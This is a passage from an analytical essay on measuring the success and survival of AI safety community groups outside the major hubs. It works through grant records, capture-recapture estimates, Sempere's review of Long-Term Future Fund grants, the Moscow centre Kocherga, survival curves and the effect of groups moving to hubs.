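| Germany's joint register portal | Companies and registered associations, whose names end in "e.V." | Free since August 2022, with an option to include deleted entries | Informal groups; a new association normally needs seven members to register |
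| Singapore's Bizfile | Companies and other businesses, with a status such as live or struck off | Name and status free; a fuller profile for a fee | Societies, which have a separate register, and informal groups |

All three registers are better for tracing a group than for finding one, because a group's legal name may contain nothing about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund list helps because it gives the legal body that receives each organisation's money. The money for the Singapore AI Safety Hub goes to Impact Academy Limited. The list gives one Czech association, Epistea, z.s., for the Prague research group, Amplifying AI Safety and Live Theory. If one of these projects ended, Epistea's entry in the register would probably not change.

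Deletion also usually comes after work has stopped, because closing an association takes paperwork that volunteers who have lost interest may put off for years. An assessor can treat the deletion date as the latest possible end of the group and look for its last event. A live entry is even weaker evidence of whether a group is still working, as the continuing charity behind AI Safety Support showed.

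Charity accounts can fill a few gaps in the funders' lists. In the discussion of private grants, a commenter pointed out that the charity behind EA Funds published its grantees in its annual report, except for individuals and grants under £25,000. Another commenter couldn't find a university grant there that should have been large enough to appear. Most grants to a new local group would fall below the limit.

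### Groups that never had a grant

Some groups appear in none of these records. A reading circle that meets in a borrowed room doesn't need a grant or a legal entity, and its organiser may never announce it outside the university. Such groups are probably the most common kind outside the hubs and the easiest to abandon.

Rejected grant applications would add some of the failures to the sample. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, with those it turned down without a full review included in the total. It paid out 327 grants, which implies roughly 550 refusals in the same period. Many of the refused applications came from individuals seeking research funding, but some would have come from founders of groups. Founders who went ahead after a refusal would belong in the cohort, and the share who gave up would show how often a refusal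 ends an attempt.

The sample would still omit people who never applied. Refused groups would also probably do worse than funded ones even if refusal had no effect, because funders refuse the projects they consider weakest. But a cohort of funded and refused applicants would be much closer to the full set of attempts than a list of grants.

Funders can't simply hand over the files, because applicants wrote them in confidence. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that when the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers passed applications to another funding platform only if the applicants had agreed to sharing, and told those applicants they had done so. Agreeing to share an application with other funders doesn't extend to researchers, so a fund would have to ask again. It could also email a short survey to refused applicants itself and give the assessor only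 the answers, or count refused projects by region and year without naming any.

### Estimating how many groups are on neither list

The overlap between two lists can show roughly how many groups are on neither. Biologists estimate fish numbers this way. They catch some, mark and release them, then see what share of the next catch has marks.

In an invented example, an assessor has 30 groups from funders' lists and 24 from founding announcements, and 12 groups are on both. That makes 30 + 24 − 12, or 42 known groups. Half of the announced groups (12 of 24) are also on the funders' lists. If the funders' lists include half of all the groups too, the 30 groups on them are half of the total, which must be 60. In general:

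estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both

This formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result: (31 × 25) ÷ 13 − 1, or about 59. So about 17 or 18 groups are on neither list. The usual 95 per cent range for Chapman's estimate runs from about 42 to 75, so the lists may be missing almost no groups or more than 30.

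The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a group neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for AI safety groups. A founder who knows people in London is more likely both to hear about grants and to post on the forums, so the same visible groups tend to appear on both lists. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low.

Suppose the region had 90 groups, of which 40 were well connected and 50 obscure. The funders' lists include 24 well-connected groups and 6 obscure ones, and the announcements include 20 well-connected groups and 4 obscure ones. If, among groups of the same kind, being in one source doesn't change the chance of being in the other, the two sources should share about 12 well-connected groups and probably no obscure ones. As before, the assessor would have 30 groups from the funders' lists, 24 from the announcements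 and 12 in both, and would again estimate 60 groups when there were 90. Of the 48 groups in neither source, 40 would be obscure, and obscure groups are the most likely to have closed.

Estimating each kind separately helps a little. Chapman's formula then gives 39 well-connected groups and 34 obscure ones, but the total of 73 is still too low. The assessor would also need a way to tell the two kinds apart, such as whether the founder had worked in a hub.

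Other faults make the estimate too high. If funders avoid projects that already have money, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. Manifund's advice to take sensitive projects elsewhere has the same effect. Name changes also raise the estimate, since an assessor who doesn't know that Belgrade AI Safety used to be AI Safety Hub Serbia would count it twice. If the assessor in the example missed 3 of the 12 shared groups, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

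The method still works if one of the two lists is biased, provided that the other includes every kind of group at the same rate. An assessor could therefore put most of the effort into making one list representative, even if it is short, for example by asking every university in a region whether it had ever had an AI safety group. The estimate cannot count groups that had no chance of being on either list, and it does not show how the missing groups turned out.

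### Contacting people whose projects failed

Tracing a closed group usually means writing to a founder who would rather not discuss it. The first email should explain who is asking and why, what the assessor already has on file, and what will be published. Correcting a short record is easier for the founder than writing out the whole story. The founder should also be able to decline without giving a reason. If they do, the assessor can record the group as "declined" instead of "not found" and still include it in the published untraced share.

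In the EU, a file of former organisers' names and email addresses is personal data, so the assessor needs a lawful basis for keeping it and should delete it when the work is done. Asking a former colleague whether a group still meets is harmless, but asking why it closed may prompt an accusation that the founder has no chance to answer.

People disagree about how much grantmakers should publish about their grants. In comments under EA Funds' announcement on private grants, several donors objected that they could no longer check where their money went. A fund manager replied that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. One of the donors suggested a compromise of publishing how much went to each type of grant without naming the recipients.

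Reporting only totals suits a study of failures, because it shows how often groups outside the hubs succeed without publicly judging a student who ran a reading group for one winter. Totals are harder for readers to check, so the assessor could have a second researcher code the same files in confidence and publish how often the two agreed. The assessor can name organisations that have published their own accounts, such as the Center for AI Policy.

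Totals can still identify people if the numbers are small. If a country has had only two groups and a table shows one failure, local readers will know whose it was. The assessor can combine countries until each cell has at least five groups. Sensitive work needs extra care. The Belgrade office gave priority to researchers from countries such as Russia and China, and some of its visitors may not want to be named in a study even if the office did well.

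## What a complete set of grants shows, and how to handle unknown outcomes

Even with a full list of names, an assessor still has to find out what became of each one, and some outcomes will stay unknown however long the search. In June 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed two rounds of one fund's grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* and could find very little about a quarter of them. The success rate changes by up to 26 percentage points depending on what a reader assumes about that quarter.

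### Two rounds of grants, two years later

Sempere evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. These rounds were more speculative than the fund's two earliest, which had gone mostly to established organisations, and some forum users had harshly criticised individual grants at the time. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, contacted almost nobody, and rated each grant's results against expectations.

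| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

The review includes failures, which the directories and maps mostly leave out, but it is a poor guide to non-hub groups today. It is more than five years old, and commenters told Sempere that by 2021 the fund had already changed a good deal since 2018. It also covers many causes and places. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round paid for a forecasting website, a biosecurity summit in the Bay Area, a psychology postdoc at Harvard and many individuals' independent research. Only one of the round's 21 grants went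 to a local community centre, Kocherga in Moscow. The review also doesn't follow every grantee from its founding, since some, such as MIRI, had already existed for many years.

The ratings depend on expectations as well as results. A long shot that led to one decent paper might count as a success, while a well-funded group that trained ten people might fall short. So the share of grants that met expectations partly measures how good the expectations were, and it can't be compared directly with a fixed target, such as CalEA's target of placing five people in jobs or fellowships.

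Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. He suggests that people tend to start out unpaid, show that they can do the work, and get funding later. If that is right, a list of grants leaves out everyone who started unpaid and gave up, and an organiser's first attempt in Lisbon or Jakarta will usually be unpaid.

### Why silence isn't the same as failure

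At first Sempere was inclined to treat a project with nothing online as unsuccessful. He changed his mind after following up on some of these grants, because several seemed to have produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge.

Many of the fund's grantees also had little online presence before their grants. A commenter in the forum thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* could name only two of the independent AI safety researchers funded in April and August 2019 who had much of a presence, though others might have been using pseudonyms. Being hard to find after a grant is not very informative if the person was also hard to find before it.

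Finding no results from a grant is evidence of failure when a success would have been public. A grant to make videos has failed if there are no videos. But a weekly discussion group at a university in Budapest could send several people into the field without leaving a page that an English-speaking searcher would find.

Sempere found 11 grants that did as well as expected or better. A rough estimate of the total depends on the share of successes his kind of search detects. If it detects 80 per cent, there were about 14 successes, or 60 per cent of the 23 grants. If it detects 90 per cent, the success rate is 53 per cent. If it detects only 65 per cent, there were about 17 successes, so all six unknown grants must have succeeded.

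Nobody knows the detection rate for Sempere's search, but an assessor of local groups could measure the rate for their own. They could ask organisers in a region to name ten groups that did well, run the usual brief search on each, and count how many they would have rated a success from that search alone. Organisers will tend to name the better-known groups, so the measured rate will probably be too high, and an estimate of total successes based on it too low.

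### The lowest and highest possible rates

Without a good estimate of the detection rate, the assessor can still work out the lowest and highest success rates that fit the data. The lowest comes from counting every grant with an unknown outcome as a failure, and the highest from counting every one as a success. Here success means "as successful as expected" or better.

| Assumption about the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
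|---|---|---|
| All failed | 48% (11 of 23) | 41% |
| Left out of the count | 65% (11 of 17) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 74% (17 of 23) | 76% |

The range is wider for money because the unknown grants were larger. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

People often leave out grants with unknown outcomes when calculating success rates. The resulting rate is accurate only if those grants succeeded as often as the known ones. For AI safety groups it is usually too high, because a group that is still running is more likely than a closed one to have a website and answer email.

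The outcomes of the five grants Sempere set aside are unknown to everyone else too. Including them makes the possible range 39 to 79 per cent by number and 33 to 81 per cent by money.

Sempere's own summary is lower than any of the figures in the table. He describes "a 30 to 40% success rate" and finds it intuitively disappointing, though he adds that it may be about right for a fund that takes risks on purpose. He doesn't show how he calculated it. He may have divided the 11 successes by all 28 grants, including those he hadn't rated, which would give 39 per cent by number and 33 per cent by money. He may also have had a stricter standard in mind, because only 26 per cent of the grants did better than expected. His table doesn't support a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent on the looser definition, even if every unknown grant failed.

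Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. A donor who would be content if 40 per cent of grants met expectations can decide from Sempere's table alone, because the worst case for the 23 rated grants is 48 per cent. A donor who wants 60 per cent needs to find out more about the grants with unknown outcomes.

The easiest way to find out more is to pick a few unknown cases at random and investigate them thoroughly. In an invented example, an assessor has traced 24 of 40 groups and found that 12 succeeded, so the success rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The assessor draws 4 of the 16 untraced groups by lot, phones former members and reads archived pages in the local language, and finds that one succeeded and three failed. If the other untraced groups are similar, about 4 of the 16 succeeded, which brings the total to 16 of 40, or 40 per cent. Four groups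 are a very small sample, so this estimate could easily be wrong, but the possible range has narrowed to between 33 and 63 per cent. Drawing by lot is essential because the four easiest groups to find would probably be the four most successful.

### What Sempere published and what he kept back

Sempere wrote a verdict and reasons for each grant he rated, and shared them privately with some of the fund's managers. He expected some grantees to find a public verdict unfair or stressful. Most had probably taken a reasonable risk that didn't work out, and he thought a bad review could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. His verdicts were also quite speculative, and a mistaken one could do a grantee disproportionate harm.

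In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) describes choosing between publishing every verdict, every verdict except the most embarrassing, only the positive ones, just two, or none. All but the first option included a summary of the totals. He published two because that seemed the least risky. One was about Robert Miles, the former RAISE lecturer, whom he considered a fairly public figure. The other was about Kocherga's founder, whom he asked for permission.

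Both verdicts were favourable. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before his $39,000 grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He rated Kocherga as successful as expected. A reader who remembered only these two examples would think everything the fund supported had worked, so the totals matter. But readers can't check the totals against the private verdicts or tell which four or five grants they might have rated differently.

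Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public review that follows a whole round of more recent AI safety grants, failures included. The nearest recent example covers grants for all kinds of projects. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten has gone through his own small grants by number, and part of his review appears in *Organizations*, an index of the blog's material. One grantee, a science journal, sent no update, so he judged it from its website and newsletter. It published about two dozen articles of uneven quality in 2023 and 2024, then closed in 2025, which was roughly what he had expected. Another grantee, listed only as "S", lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank. A search for AI safety grants would miss that person, since the grant was for a political campaign.

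### Kocherga from 2015 to its closure

Kocherga was a community centre in Moscow for rationalists, people who try to reason and make decisions better and who mostly met through LessWrong. Its founder, Slava Matyukhin, opened it in a basement in September 2015 and covered its losses with savings from his previous job. Visitors paid by the minute, and tea, biscuits and most events were free.

In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a 2018 appeal for donations, Matyukhin reported 40 to 50 events a month, about 1,000 visits a month, and more than 150 people who had taken its paid courses over three years. The centre was losing between $1,000 and $3,000 a month and had two or three months of cash left. An assessor that summer would have had good reason to expect it to close.

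Matyukhin wrote in early 2019 that one effective altruism funder had turned Kocherga down and asked him to apply again, and that another had sent him back to the first. He had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund wasn't relevant to his project. It then gave him $50,000, enough to cover losses of $3,000 a month for well over a year. That fits his later account to Sempere that the grant kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which Kocherga supported itself.

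By June 2021 the events had moved online, with 8 to 12 a week and 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere noted that the project still existed, that a non-Russian would find it hard to judge, and that the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

Kocherga no longer exists. When a reader asked, probably around 2025, whether it was still active, Matyukhin replied that the physical space had closed during the pandemic and that online events had continued for about two years. He left the country after the war in Ukraine began, and the project was mostly dead from then on. A few months before his reply, he shut the last chats and archived the website. He sometimes thought of writing a post-mortem but wasn't sure he would.

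| Date of judgement | State of Kocherga | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | Busy centre, almost out of money | Active, at risk |
| June 2021 | Online events only, paying its own way | Active; as successful as expected |
| End of 2022 | Founder abroad, little or no activity | Dormant |
| Around 2025 | Chats shut, website archived | Closed |

Sempere's verdict was fair when he gave it. Recoding the grant as a failure now because the centre closed would lower his minimum success rate from 48 to 43 per cent. But the grant was meant to keep a centre open, and it did so for about a year. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the donor was paying for a year of events or a lasting institution, which Sempere didn't have to decide in his 2021 review.

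Kocherga illustrates the dating problem, but it isn't evidence about AI safety groups, because it mainly taught reasoning skills and would fail the rule that at least half of a group's work must be on AI safety. Matyukhin thought it probably led some people to go into AI safety or move to the United States, but said this was hard to measure. Some of its work also outlived it. Matyukhin reports that the centre handed out about 5,000 copies of a popular rationalist novel to 3,000 people, and he later worked on Squiggle Hub, a website for sharing probabilistic estimates.

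Matyukhin's comments also mention a smaller group that almost any list would miss. Around 2016, five or six people in Moscow tried to start an effective altruism group. Those who cared most about AI safety mainly wanted to study mathematics or computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI. The group fizzled out for lack of time, shared vision and organisational capacity. Matyukhin mentions this in reply to a reader's question about effective altruism in Russia, and he doesn't give a refused grant as a reason.

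### Survival curves

Kocherga was active at three years, operating online at five, and closed at ten. An assessor can describe a whole cohort this way with a survival curve, which gives the share of groups still active at each age. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, also uses data from groups that are still running but too young to have reached the later ages.

For each year of life, the assessor works out what share of the groups followed through that year survived it. Multiplying these shares gives the chance that a group lasts from founding to a given age. In the invented example below, 20 groups started at different times. When the assessor stops looking, four of the survivors are only one year old and three are only two, so those seven leave the calculation after their last complete year.

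| Year of life | Groups followed | Closed that year | Survived that year | Survived since founding | Same, with five late additions wrongly backdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 83% | 50% | 63% |

The curve gives an estimated three-year survival rate of 50 per cent. Twelve of the 20 groups still exist, but that 60 per cent overstates three-year survival because seven of the 12 are less than three years old. Excluding those seven gives 5 of 13, or 38 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out young groups that are still open but counts young groups that closed.

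The method assumes that recent groups will fare like earlier ones at the same age. A surge of funding or a war would make that assumption false. The sample is also so small that one more closure in the third year would have changed the three-year figure to 40 per cent.

The last column shows the effect of adding groups in hindsight. Suppose the assessor finds a directory with five more groups, each first listed at two years old and still open at three. Treating them as followed since their founding adds five survivors to each of the first two years, although any similar group that closed in those years had no chance of being listed. Three-year survival then appears to be 63 per cent. The correct method is to count the five only from age two, when they were listed. They then affect only the third year, and the figure is 55 per cent.

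The 1.1 per cent yearly closure rate in McAleese's 2025 table has the same fault, and grant lists can have it too. Kocherga was three and a half years old when the Long-Term Future Fund funded it, so its first three years can't count as evidence that centres of its kind survive that long. An assessor can avoid this by counting from the grant date, but that measures how long groups last after a grant rather than after founding.

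When a group's outcome is unknown, the assessor can stop following it at its last dated sign of work or record it as closed on that date. The first method assumes that the group then did as well as the others. Drawing a survival curve with each method shows how much the choice affects the result. For volunteer groups, the lower curve, which counts them as closed, will often be nearer the truth.

### Survival rates in other fields

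An assessor who can't trace enough AI safety groups may want to know how long new organisations usually last. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has long reported that a little under half of new enterprises in the EU are still active after five years. A constant closure rate of about 15 per cent a year would produce that result.

Two figures are more relevant to AI safety groups. One in five of Charity Entrepreneurship's charities shut down within two years without significant impact, which is about 11 per cent a year. The 21 groups on McAleese's 2022 list disappeared at a rate of about 7 per cent a year. If each rate held steady for five years, 57 per cent of the charities and 70 per cent of the groups would remain. The rates probably wouldn't hold steady, because young organisations tend to close faster than older ones.

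All three figures need adjusting before they apply to a reading group in Warsaw. Businesses close when customers stop paying, whereas a volunteer group has few costs and can stay dormant for years. Eurostat counts a business as active if it has turnover or employees, and many local AI safety groups have neither, so it would not count them as ever having started. Eurostat also usually counts a business as surviving if a new company takes over its activity, which matches the rule of following a group through a change of owner. The other two figures are probably too favourable, because Charity Entrepreneurship's founders had support and most groups on McAleese's 2022 list were already well known.

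These base rates are most useful for spotting incomplete lists. If a directory of small volunteer groups implies that 95 per cent survive for five years, as McAleese's 2025 table does for technical groups, the directory is probably missing groups that failed. They are less useful for filling in unknown outcomes. Being untraceable is a sign of trouble, so a group that nobody can trace is probably less likely to have survived than the average group of its age.

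## Whether the correction changes the comparison with the hubs

Groups in the hubs close too, as the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Humanity Institute did, so counting only survivors overstates the success rate there as well. If it makes both rates 20 points too high, the gap between hub and non-hub groups is still right. Otherwise, the gap is wrong by the difference between the two overstatements.

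### Two cohorts that look equal

The table sets the invented cohort of 40 non-hub groups beside an equally invented cohort of 40 hub groups.

| | Non-hub groups | Hub groups |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 40 | 40 |
| Still exist (successful) | 16 (8) | 28 (14) |
| Closed (successful) | 24 (2) | 12 (2) |
| Survivors-only rate | 50% | 50% |
| Full-cohort rate | 25% | 40% |
| Overstatement | 25 points | 10 points |

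An assessor who looks only at the surviving groups concludes that location makes no difference, although hub groups overall succeeded 1.6 times as often as groups elsewhere. Counting only survivors overstates the success rate less in the hubs, mainly because 30 per cent of the groups there closed, compared with 60 per cent elsewhere.

Nobody knows whether real hubs lose fewer groups than other places. A hub group can replace a departing leader more easily and meet funders in person, but it pays higher rents, and its staff can change jobs without moving house. If 24 of the 40 hub groups had closed without succeeding, and 8 of the 16 survivors had succeeded, the hub success rate would be 20 per cent, and the non-hub groups would be ahead after the correction.

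Knowing about failures in only one place can distort the comparison more than knowing about none. An assessor using a list like McAleese's 2025 table, which includes no closures in continental Europe or Asia, might compare the full-cohort rate for the hubs, 40 per cent, with the survivors-only rate for everywhere else, 50 per cent. The non-hub groups would then look 10 points better than the hubs when they were 15 points worse.

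### Groups that move to a hub

Now suppose four of the successful hub groups started outside the hubs and moved. The assessor found nobody at their old addresses and recorded them as closures there, so the two cohorts contain 80 records but only 76 groups.

| How the four movers count | Non-hub groups | Hub groups |
|---|---|---|
| As closures at home and successes in the hub | 25% (10 of 40) | 40% (16 of 40) |
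| By place of founding | 35% (14 of 40) | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Left out of both cohorts | 28% (10 of 36) | 33% (12 of 36) |

Counting organisations by where they were founded reverses the ranking, but only narrowly. If three organisations had moved instead of four, the hubs would still lead by 35 per cent to 32.5 per cent.

A founder choosing where to start should count groups by where they were founded, because moving to London and flourishing there is one possible outcome of starting in Prague. A donor who wants a lasting community in Prague should count a group that makes this move as a loss. Leaving out groups that moved is harder to defend, since in this example it removes only successes. Counting by place of founding can give the home city too much credit if a group needed the move to succeed, so an assessor should record whether the group met the target before or after it left.

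The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing suffering on an enormous scale, is a real example. Volunteers started it in 2013, and it became a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation. The charity explained in *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) that it had moved to London to attract and keep staff and work with researchers there and in Oxford. Around the same time, it dropped the project's old name, the Foundational Research Institute. According to the center's *Transparency*, the work passed to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the Swiss charity ceased operations in 2025.

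An assessor using Swiss records could code this as a closure in 2025, and one using British records could code it as a new group in 2021. Under the coding rule, it is one group that began in 2013 at the earliest and later relocated, provided at least half of its work was on AI safety.

Nobody seems to have counted such moves among AI safety groups, but researchers have counted them among start-ups. Weik, Achleitner and Braun collected data on 11,000 European start-ups with venture capital, according to TUM's summary, *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups published in Research Policy*. Only 6 per cent moved to another country, but they created 17 per cent of the whole group's value. According to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, cited in the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025), about 10 per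 cent of the EU's fast-growing young companies move abroad, and nearly 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth over $1 billion, moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021.

In the invented cohort, the movers are 10 per cent of the non-hub groups and 29 per cent of their successes, so the example is not extreme by the standards of ambitious companies, but it probably is extreme for volunteer groups. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the relocation rate at 3.3 to 4.3 per cent for European start-ups with venture capital and only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for comparable ones without it.

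Part of a company's success may come from the move, but Weik, who compared 555 start-ups that went to the United States with those that stayed, notes that stronger companies were more likely to move in the first place. The JRC found that 97 per cent of the venture-backed companies that relocated kept some operations at home, so the number of movers depends heavily on whether an assessor goes by headquarters or by staff.

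An up-to-date directory may show only where a group is now. *The new argonauts*, a study of venture-backed companies around the world, avoided this problem by comparing 16 copies of one database, downloaded over 20 years. It identified 1,078 companies that had migrated, or 1.4 per cent. An assessor could compare dated copies of the AISafety.com map in the same way.

Groups also expand out of the hubs. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research organisation, opened an office in Singapore in August 2026, its first outside the United States, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). A count by present location could record the office as a success for Singapore. But it is evidence that a well-established organisation can open a branch there, which is much easier than starting a new group.

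### If only the large successes matter

A funder who practises hits-based giving might reject the whole comparison. If a few enormous successes justify the other grants, the share of groups that place five people in jobs is a poor measure of whether the money was well spent.

Karnofsky (2016) made the case for this approach in *Hits-based giving*, when he was one of two people who approved grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he regards them as equally promising. He is willing to back work that is "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible gain is large enough. He also argues that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks, because they need neither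 a profit nor the approval of a wide audience.

His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. These are famous successes, and the list omits donors who took similar risks and achieved nothing. The examples are good evidence that very large hits occur, which is all that part of his argument needs, but they can't show how often. Sempere's success rate can't show this either, because it counts large and small successes alike. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out how often such hits occur and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

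The objection is right that a success rate alone can't guide a hits-based funder, who also needs to know the cost of each hit, including the cost of the failures. Suppose, as before, that each survivor cost $600,000 and each closed group $150,000, and that the non-hub cohort produced one hit and the hub cohort two.

| Cost per hit | Non-hub groups | Hub groups |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | $9.6 million | $8.4 million |
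| Full cohort | $13.2 million | $9.3 million |
| Full cohort, if one hub hit began elsewhere | $6.9 million | $18 million |

Including the closed groups raises the cost per hit by 38 per cent outside the hubs and by 11 per cent inside them. If the single non-hub hit had come from 200 attempts instead of 40, at the same average cost per attempt, it would have cost $66 million. Crediting one hit to the place where its group began changes the comparison even more than including the closed groups does.

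These figures assume that groups cost the same to run everywhere, which is unlikely. Each ordinary success costs about $1.16 million in the hub cohort and $1.32 million in the non-hub cohort. The hubs lose that advantage if their groups cost about 14 per cent more to run, and the difference in rent and salaries between San Francisco and Belgrade is probably much larger.

People also disagree about where hits are likely. Austin Chen, the Manifund founder who gave money to the Belgrade office, later raised money for a shared space in San Francisco, arguing in *Fundraising for Mox* (2025) that much of the important work on AI happens in the city. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the EU AI Office in Brussels, like its American and British counterparts, needs outside expertise to do its basic job, and that philanthropists can help pay for it. So a European policy group might achieve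 something there that a group in Berkeley could not. Neither argument is evidence of how often such groups succeed, but both are reasons to expect the size of a hit to depend on location.

### When a closure is a funder's decision

AI Safety Support and Arkose both ran out of grant money. A group's survival depends partly on its access to funders, which may be worse outside the hubs.

A few donors provide most of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of rough estimates from 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, more than twice the total for all the other funders it lists. Coefficient Giving runs open calls but usually finds its grantees through its own research, so it helps to be known to its staff. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that programme officers were often friends with the people best suited to advise them. He accepted the risk of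 a bubble because he thought that excluding friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. A founder in Sofia has fewer chances to form these friendships.

Few funders rule out a location, but their terms can still favour some places. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, had no geographic restrictions but warned that charities outside the United States might face extra checks. Its typical grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year, far more than the Belgrade office's rent and utilities, which came to about €6,600 a year. The Foresight Institute says in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* that it awards around $3 million a year and strongly prefers applicants who will work from its spaces in San Francisco or Berlin, which favours groups in Berlin over those in Lisbon.

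Talos, a European AI policy fellowship, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 went on to roles in AI policy and safety. It is still seeking €200,000, enough for ten six-month placements at €20,000 each, partly to fund placements in government and elsewhere that its existing funders can't support because of their own institutional constraints. If those placements don't happen, their quality will have little to do with it.

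Funders can also keep a group alive. Seed donors cover the baseline costs of the Centre for Future Generations for its first five years, according to CFG's *Our funding*, so surviving that long will be weak evidence that its work is good. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports a wider field than AI safety, renewed its support for 14 organisations for two years, according to *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. That averages about €64,000 a year for each organisation, and some might have closed without it.

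In the invented cohorts, nearly all of the hubs' lead comes from survival. Suppose better access to money had kept 12 more non-hub groups open, raising non-hub survival to the hubs' 70 per cent. If the 12 succeeded as often as the other survivors, the non-hub success rate would rise from 25 to about 38 per cent, and the hubs' lead would shrink from 15 points to about 2. That assumption is generous, because funders try to refuse the weakest applicants. If only a quarter of the 12 succeeded, the non-hub rate would be about 30 per cent.

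For a founder who will face the same funders, 25 per cent remains the right figure, because closures caused by lack of money are part of the risk. A large funder should be more careful, because its own grant decisions affect the figure. If it refuses most applicants from Eastern Europe and then cites the region's low survival rate as a reason to refuse more, its evidence is partly the result of its earlier refusals. A better test would compare groups that only just received a grant with groups that only just missed one, in the hubs and elsewhere. These groups should be of similar quality, so a difference in survival would mostly reflect the money.

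Money can't explain every difference between places. A research engineer in Tokyo, who also teaches technical AI safety there, titled an essay *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*. Hub groups run short of money too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had moved to London several years earlier, had a much smaller budget in 2023 than in 2022 because of a funding shortfall.

The same pull affects companies. *Relocation to Get Venture Capital* finds that American ventures without venture capital were more likely to move to California or Massachusetts if they began in states where it was scarce. TUM reports that foreign investment, especially from American investors, strongly predicts that a European start-up will relocate. If AI safety groups behave similarly, a shortage of money at home causes two of the problems in the comparison, because it closes some groups and leads others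 to move to the hubs, where they are counted as hub organisations.

### How much forty groups can settle

Even with a perfect count of 40 groups in each place, the gap between 25 and 40 per cent could be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the non-hub groups to 35 points in favour of the hubs. An assessor would need about 150 groups in each place to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 15 points. The AISafety.com map had only about 20 entries for all of continental Europe and Asia.

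Hits are rarer, so chance affects them more. Suppose a non-hub group has a 1 in 40 chance of becoming a hit and a hub group has a 1 in 20 chance. A cohort of 40 non-hub groups would have no hits 36 per cent of the time, and would have at least as many hits as a cohort of 40 hub groups about 39 per cent of the time.

This is a strong objection to ranking places by a few small cohorts, but the missing failures still matter. Survivorship bias, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink as the cohorts grow. With 4,000 groups in each place and the same pattern of closures, a survivors-only count would still show 50 per cent for both, and the assessor would be much more confident in the wrong answer. The objection also applies mainly to predictions, because a complete count of the groups that started in 2020 to 2022 gives the true rates for those groups, however few there were.

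An assessor can reduce the effect of chance by combining several founding periods and by using outcomes that many groups can achieve, such as the number of people placed per $100,000 spent. Because one group's large success can decide the result, the assessor can also recalculate each place's figure without its largest success, and again with that success credited to the place where the group began. If either change reverses the ranking, there is too little data to rank the two places.
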